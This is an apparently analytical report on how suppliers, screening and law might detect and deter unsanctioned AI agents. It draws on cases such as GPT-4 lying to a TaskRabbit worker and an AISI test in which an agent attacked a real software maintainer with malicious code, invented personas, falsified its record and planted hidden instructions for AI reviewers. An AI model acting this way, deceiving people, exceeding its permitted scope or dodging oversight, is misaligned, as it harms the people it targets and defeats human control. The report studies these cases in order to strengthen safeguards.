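Researchers usually study this with a *Turing test*, in which a judge holds a conversation and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge chatted by text with one partner for five minutes, which resembles a seller dealing with one customer at a time. The judges thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, and thought real people were human only 67% of the time.

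Mistaking real people for AIs would be a serious problem for a seller. At those rates, a company with 1,000 customers, one of them an AI, that refused everyone who seemed artificial would turn away about 330 real people and still be slightly more likely than not to serve the AI.

The same researchers later ran a harder version, described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, for five or fifteen minutes, and had to pick the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 what sort of character to play, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. Bergen thinks the models could seem human but weren't as good at working out how to do it. That would have put an agent acting without a person's help at a disadvantage, though agents have since invented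 their own characters.

Judges in these experiments knew they might be talking to an AI and were trying to catch it, which a salesperson answering emails usually isn't doing. In Invoca's May 2026 survey of 693 American consumers, about two in three had mistaken a company's AI agent for a person, according to ZDNet Korea's *상담원, 사람인 줄 알았는데 AI"…소비자 3명 중 2명은 속는다* (2026). This is weak evidence, because Invoca sells software for handling customer calls.

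*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats between people and AI agents. The people correctly identified some of the agents, but half of the participants they labelled as human were AI. Message length may have been a clue, since the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. Length wouldn't help a supplier much, because business emails are often long.

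People have recognized AI more often when it speaks. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine AI voice systems and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the AI to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm and emotion sounded wrong. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least, so training might help sales staff.

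A phone call could therefore have been a useful check in 2025. Li and colleagues had collected their judgements by September of that year, and voice systems have presumably improved since, so a call is probably less useful now. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AI callers later debated politics with 4,300 American adults. The study measured how persuasive the callers were, not whether people could tell they were AI.

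### The worker who asked

A worker who wonders whether a customer is an AI may still serve it if it gives a plausible explanation. In 2023, OpenAI described a safety test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. GPT-4 needed to get past a *CAPTCHA*, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

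The researchers carried out GPT-4's actions on the website and gave it hints, though people often retell this story as if it had done everything alone. It was also a single conversation about a trivial job. Still, the worker had the right suspicion and dropped it after hearing an excuse they couldn't verify.

Developers could train AI systems to tell the truth when asked whether they are AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) treats this honesty as a property of the model itself. Such training would help sellers deal with well-behaved agents, but a seller couldn't rely on an unsanctioned agent's answer, because that agent is already doing something its developer or operator didn't allow.

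### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried much harder to get past a suspicious person, according to the *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that created RepliBench. AISI was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

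In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent seems to have decided, wrongly, that a public software project was connected to the challenge. It submitted malicious code to the project, researched its maintainers, and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code.

Another user warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the agent then posed as one of the people it had invented and claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It also wrote in Danish to a maintainer who spoke the language. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, and the maintainer refused the code.

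AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm. But it judged that in several cases they had nearly succeeded, and that their failure depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One suspicious outsider opened the malicious code in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes.

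The people AISI's agents were deceiving noticed before AISI did. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI also warned against reading too much into the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had also misconfigured some runs, so that the agent believed it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI couldn't say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or to what extent the agent believed it was in an exercise.

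Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take the incident. In the Scientific American article *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She is more worried about people who deliberately give agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident very seriously because agents from several developers have behaved in similar ways.

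This was a code review, not a hardware sale, and the maintainer could refuse more easily than most sellers could. The maintainer could read the code and see what it would do, whereas a manufacturer can't tell from a motor controller what the customer wants it for. The discussion was public, so a stranger could post a warning. Sellers also lose money when they refuse a customer. But a seller would have required payment and a delivery address, which the agent never had to provide.

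### What stopped the other agents?

AISI later recreated the incident using simulated people and websites. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually said the attack would harm a real person.

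They also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or less. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so they may be less safe than they appeared in these tests.

Mythos 5 and two other models usually stopped because of practical obstacles rather than ethical objections to the attack. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on its plan after it failed to get an email account and a CAPTCHA blocked it from opening an account on GitHub, the site that hosts such projects. Automated barriers at sign-up can therefore stop an agent before any person has to become suspicious, though the agent in the real incident managed to open several accounts. The researchers expect these models to attack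 more often where attacking is easier.

### People who work for agents

An AI agent that needs physical work done could try to hire someone openly. In February 2026 a website opened where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent can post a job or search for workers by skill and location, and the site holds the payment until the work is done. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible there on 20 February.

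At least 99 of the jobs came through channels built for software instead of the ordinary web page. People can use those channels too, so we can't be sure an AI chose to post any particular job. Still, some posts look like an agent's work. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another offered $90 for designing a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied.

The site seems to have paid more attention to workers' identities than to clients'. Workers' profiles could carry identity-verification badges, but the site labelled the client as "human" in 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that workers could not reliably tell whether they were working for a person, an AI agent or some other automated system.

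The researchers also found that the site lacked basic screening of jobs. Some clients wanted workers to open accounts for them or impersonate somebody at a job interview. Seven simple rules would have flagged 52 of the jobs, only one of which was harmless.

The study covers one site in its first weeks, and the site may have added checks since then. Posting a job also doesn't mean anyone completes it. One researcher did a small task as part of an application, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

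Workers on this site know that an AI might hire them, because that is what the site is for. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Registering takes little commitment, but most people probably wouldn't refuse a job just because the client was an AI. Many seem willing to accept a one-off task from an AI, though Lee hoped that people wouldn't put up with one directing them through cameras and earpieces.

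They know much less about who is responsible for the client or what the job is for. HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* points out that a software client may be hard to identify, locate or hold accountable. A courier delivering a human stranger's box may not know what it is for either, but the police can at least look for the stranger.

### Will a suspicious person remain the best safeguard?

Several of the most encouraging results in this field came from people who thought something was odd. The software maintainer refused the code, the DN42 volunteers questioned the agent's request, and a foreign seller asked an American state about GAO's forged licence. A person can notice a problem that no rule covers and ask someone else about it.

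Critics reply that vigilance won't last as orders multiply. The experts who researched DNA customers by hand took 15.6 minutes per customer, which allows about 30 customers in an eight-hour day. If AI agents increased enquiries tenfold and the company hired nobody else, its staff would have about a minute and a half per customer. This could happen without any bad intent, because honest customers' agents also send enquiries.

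Legitimate orders from AI agents would also make suppliers less vigilant. A supplier may look into a strangely polished order if it receives only one a year. But if half its customers order through agents, knowing that an AI placed an order will barely help it judge whether the order is legitimate.

Sellers will probably respond by using more AI, but AI has so far been poor at recognising other AI. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. In the voice experiment, nine general-purpose AI models couldn't reliably distinguish human speech from machine speech, though Li and colleagues also built a specialised program that did much better. An AI reviewer may also be vulnerable in ways a person isn't. In AISI's test, the agent left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to follow.

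But AI reviewers don't get tired, so a company could use them for routine research and have its staff review the orders that look wrong, much as careful DNA suppliers already do with their screening software.

Staff therefore seem most likely to stay vigilant where software can pick out the few orders that need scrutiny. A circuit-board maker has no list of dangerous designs to check orders against, so its staff would have to be suspicious of every customer, when the order is usually for a harmless board from someone whose payment has gone through.

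## Does one careless supplier undo the checks of all the others?

A dishonest buyer needs only one supplier to accept the order. If 199 of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA checked every order, a buyer who knew which one didn't could order from that one. By this weakest-link argument, checks by only some suppliers give almost no protection, though those suppliers still pay for them.

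In its June 2026 guide to DNA security, IFP argues that one careless supplier doesn't undo the checks of all the others. It says that a buyer who can't tell which suppliers check orders may decide not to order at all, and that a supplier that catches a bad order can tell the police, who may stop the buyer before the next attempt.

### Hidden car trackers

IFP compares DNA screening to LoJack, a radio tracker that American drivers began hiding in their cars in the 1980s. Police could follow the signal to a stolen car, but thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. IFP says car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Some of the decline may have had other causes, since crime fell across America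 in the 1990s. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, the study behind that summary, Ayres and Levitt argue that a hidden device protects other people's cars too, whereas a visible lock may send the thief to another car.

Ford put LoJack in certain models in four Mexican states and advertised this widely, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) estimates that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars. That prevented about 119 thefts a year, but thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22.

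About a fifth of the crime moved elsewhere, much less than the weakest-link argument would predict. But an AI agent would probably switch suppliers more readily than the car thieves switched states, because opening another website is easier than traveling to another state.

Checks on computing may also be harder to hide than checks on DNA. A DNA supplier's software screens an order after the customer places it, so customers can't easily tell whether anyone is screening. If a cloud company asks for a passport at sign-up, anyone who opens the form can see that.

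### IFP's model

In 2025 the guide's writers worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert, to model how much a given level of screening coverage improves safety. Their model follows one person trying to get dangerous DNA. Fear or the police may stop this person before they order anything. Otherwise they pick a supplier, and they succeed if it doesn't screen, whether they knew that or chose it by luck, or if its screening fails. A supplier that catches the order may report it. If the buyer is still free and willing, they try again.

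IFP found that raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because a dangerous buyer will probably still reach a supplier that doesn't screen. The benefits start to grow rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP therefore wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It calls this figure "more of a target than a threshold", since 75% would be far better than 30%, and 85% better still. Even at 90%, some dangerous buyers would get through.

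These results seem to conflict with LoJack, which apparently worked at under 2% coverage. One likely explanation is that car thieves steal repeatedly. If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of stealing at least one with a tracker. Someone who needs a single order of DNA runs the risk only a few times. An unsanctioned agent could be in either position. If it bought only one server, it might never encounter a seller who checked, but if it kept buying machines for new copies of itself, it eventually would.

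The writers have a stake in these conclusions, since their employer, Sentinel Bio, funds this kind of work. The Institute for Progress lists one of them, Joshua Monrad, as a co-founder of Sentinel Bio and an adviser to the OpenAI Foundation. The guide doesn't list the probabilities behind its results, though readers can ask for the model, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. To their credit, the writers put coverage ahead of AI redesign even though Sentinel Bio has funded a company that builds tools to resist AI redesign.

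### A worked illustration

A much simpler calculation shows why it matters what happens after a refusal. The numbers are invented, and this is not IFP's model.

Let *c* be coverage, *e* the chance that a supplier who checks catches a bad order, and *s* the chance that getting caught stops the buyer for good. The buyer tries suppliers at random until one fills the order or somebody stops the buyer.

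Each order has a probability *ce* of reaching a supplier who checks and catches it, so it succeeds with probability 1 − *ce*. After a refusal, the buyer carries on with probability 1 − *s* and is back where they started. If *P* is the chance of succeeding in the end, then:

*P* = (1 − *ce*) + *ce*(1 − *s*)*P*

Solving for *P* gives:

*P* = (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *s*))

Suppose checks catch 90% of bad orders, so *e* = 0.9. The buyer's chance of eventual success is then:

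| Coverage | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 96% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

If a refusal never stops the buyer for good (*s* = 0), the weakest-link argument is right. The buyer eventually succeeds unless every supplier checks and every check works. Anything less only delays the buyer, who would need between three and four orders on average at 80% coverage.

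Reporting and shared records matter because they can raise *s*. If coverage is 80% and *s* is 0.1, the buyer has an 80% chance of success. Persuading every remaining supplier to check would reduce this to 53%, while raising *s* to 0.5 with coverage still at 80% would reduce it to 44%.

Coverage also achieves little if the checks are poor. A circuit-board maker has no list of dangerous designs, so it might catch only 10% of the orders it should refuse. Even if every board maker checked and *s* were 0.5, the buyer would still succeed 95% of the time.

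The illustration leaves out several things. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't check will succeed whatever the coverage, while one who needs several separate orders will succeed less often than the table shows. The illustration also omits people who never order because they are afraid of getting caught.

### What would make an AI give up?

Fear of prison may make a person give up after one refusal. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise argues that punishing an AI agent has no demonstrated effect on what it does next.

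Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think legal penalties could deter an AI agent whether or not it can feel fear. An agent pursuing a goal already adjusts its plans when something becomes slow or expensive, and they expect it to respond to a penalty the same way.

There is some evidence for this, but a small, unlikely fine can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 AI models to choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the instructions said that the law required a certified supplier and didn't mention a penalty, ten of the models obeyed every time. One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, obeyed only 34% of the time when the instructions added an unlikely fine of $2,400, but 100% of the time when the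 fine was large and likely.

The small fine seems to have led agents to treat breaking the law as an expense worth paying. News that another company had been fined had the opposite effect on some models, and raised the compliance of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92% in one condition. But these agents were working for a company that would pay the fine, and an unsanctioned agent might not care what happened to the person whose name it was using.

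Warnings also affect some models much more than others. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a cue in the instructions cut Kimi K3's cheating from 95% to 43% but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen models.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested punishment in a simulated town of AI agents that could steal from and attack one another. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. No crimes occurred in runs where the software blocked them before they took effect. These results favour refusal over punishment, but all the agents used Grok models, and the main offender's instructions had encouraged its behaviour. The researchers also helped design the system they tested.

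An unsanctioned agent may still risk being shut down by its operator if it is discovered. This is the closest equivalent to arrest, but how well it works probably depends on whose name the agent used. If the agent ordered through its operator's account, *s* might be high, because a seller's query could go straight to the operator. *s* might be close to zero if the agent used an invented name, since the seller might have nobody to warn. Nobody seems to have measured *s* in either case.

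Shutting down one copy might not achieve much either. Arbel and colleagues argue that this depends on what holds the goal. If every copy of a model has the same goal, the others can keep pursuing it after one is shut down.

A replaceable identity would lower *s* further. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says AI agents lack "identity friction", the difficulty people have in changing their bodies and relationships to escape punishment. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) use an economic model to show that the fear of losing a good reputation no longer restrains a seller who can easily start again under a new identity. By the same reasoning, a buyer who can return under another name probably has little to fear from a refusal.

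But a new copy of an agent doesn't come with a new bank account. Arbel and colleagues say starting another copy of an AI is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. Sellers deal with the person or company named on the account, so if they check that identity well, the agent needs a new identity as well as a new copy for each attempt.

### Legal duties and audits

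A law that applies to a whole market is the most direct way to raise coverage. The American bill to make DNA screening compulsory would do this, with penalties of up to $750,000 for companies that break the rules, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Senator Tom Cotton's office, which announced the bill, says several large suppliers support it. They presumably want their competitors to have to pay for checks too. IFP adds that under a national duty, buyers have to assume that any supplier in the country might screen.

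However, a duty applies only within the jurisdiction that imposes it. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of American state rules, and a patchwork of national rules has the same weakness. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules meant to restrain it.

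The cost falls on every customer, nearly all of them honest. IFP compares it to the $5.60 that American airline passengers pay for security on each one-way trip. The comparison may be fair for a gene costing $100, but a similar charge would be hard to justify on a server that rents for a few dollars. Requiring cloud providers to identify every customer would also end anonymous renting for people with good reasons to want it, such as dissidents.

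Audits mainly raise *e* by finding suppliers that document checks but don't carry them out. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says Cotton's bill would include both audits and adversarial testing. Covert tests intrude less on customers' privacy than audits do, because testers can use invented customers, while auditors see real customers' records in a supplier's files. Suppliers would probably raise prices to cover the cost.

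Dishonest buyers could use published results, just as they could use the planned American list of approved DNA suppliers. But if regulators kept the results secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone was improving.

### Records shared between suppliers

Shared records can raise *s* because the next supplier can see that the last one caught the buyer. Suppliers can also use them to spot a customer who is splitting a suspicious order between several companies. IFP says work has begun on a clearinghouse for detecting split DNA orders.

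American pharmacies have tried something similar with pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine. They linked their sales records electronically to block anyone who tried to buy more than the legal limit. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) found that the system blocked such sales and helped police investigate, but didn't reduce the number of drug labs. The limit applied to each individual, and the labs were getting their supplies from groups of people.

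Oregon and Mississippi instead required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and the number of meth labs fell. A doctor had to vouch for each buyer, much as a biosafety officer can vouch for a scientist. GAO couldn't tell how much extra time and money honest patients spent as a result.

An AI agent using several names would create the same difficulty as a group of buyers, because a supplier who looks up one name won't find the records for the others. Shared records are therefore likely to work much better with a strong identity check than alone.

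They also carry the greatest risk to privacy. Orders can reveal a scientist's unpublished research or a company's next product. Cotton's bill would require suppliers to support privacy-protecting methods of detecting split orders, according to PolicyRisk.

Sharing suspicions would also make mistakes more serious. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 customers, reviewers wrongly suspected about 1,000 honest ones. If the company shared every suspicion, those customers might struggle to buy from anyone. Suppliers could reduce this harm by sharing only cases they had investigated and by giving customers a way to correct the record.

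IFP proposes a credential that would also save honest customers time and money, because a researcher could prove their legitimacy once and then use the proof with every supplier. But anyone who stole the credential might gain access to all those suppliers at once.

Whoever keeps the shared record would have a lot of power. In the simulated town, the record proved 92% of reported crimes when agents could report them from anywhere, and 42% when reports relied on witnesses. But when Hyland-Wood and colleagues let one organisation run the system and cheat, it upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports against innocent ones. Letting every organisation verify the record for itself prevented this. Suppliers who did the same would need a way to verify one another's reports without seeing everything their competitors' customers had bought.
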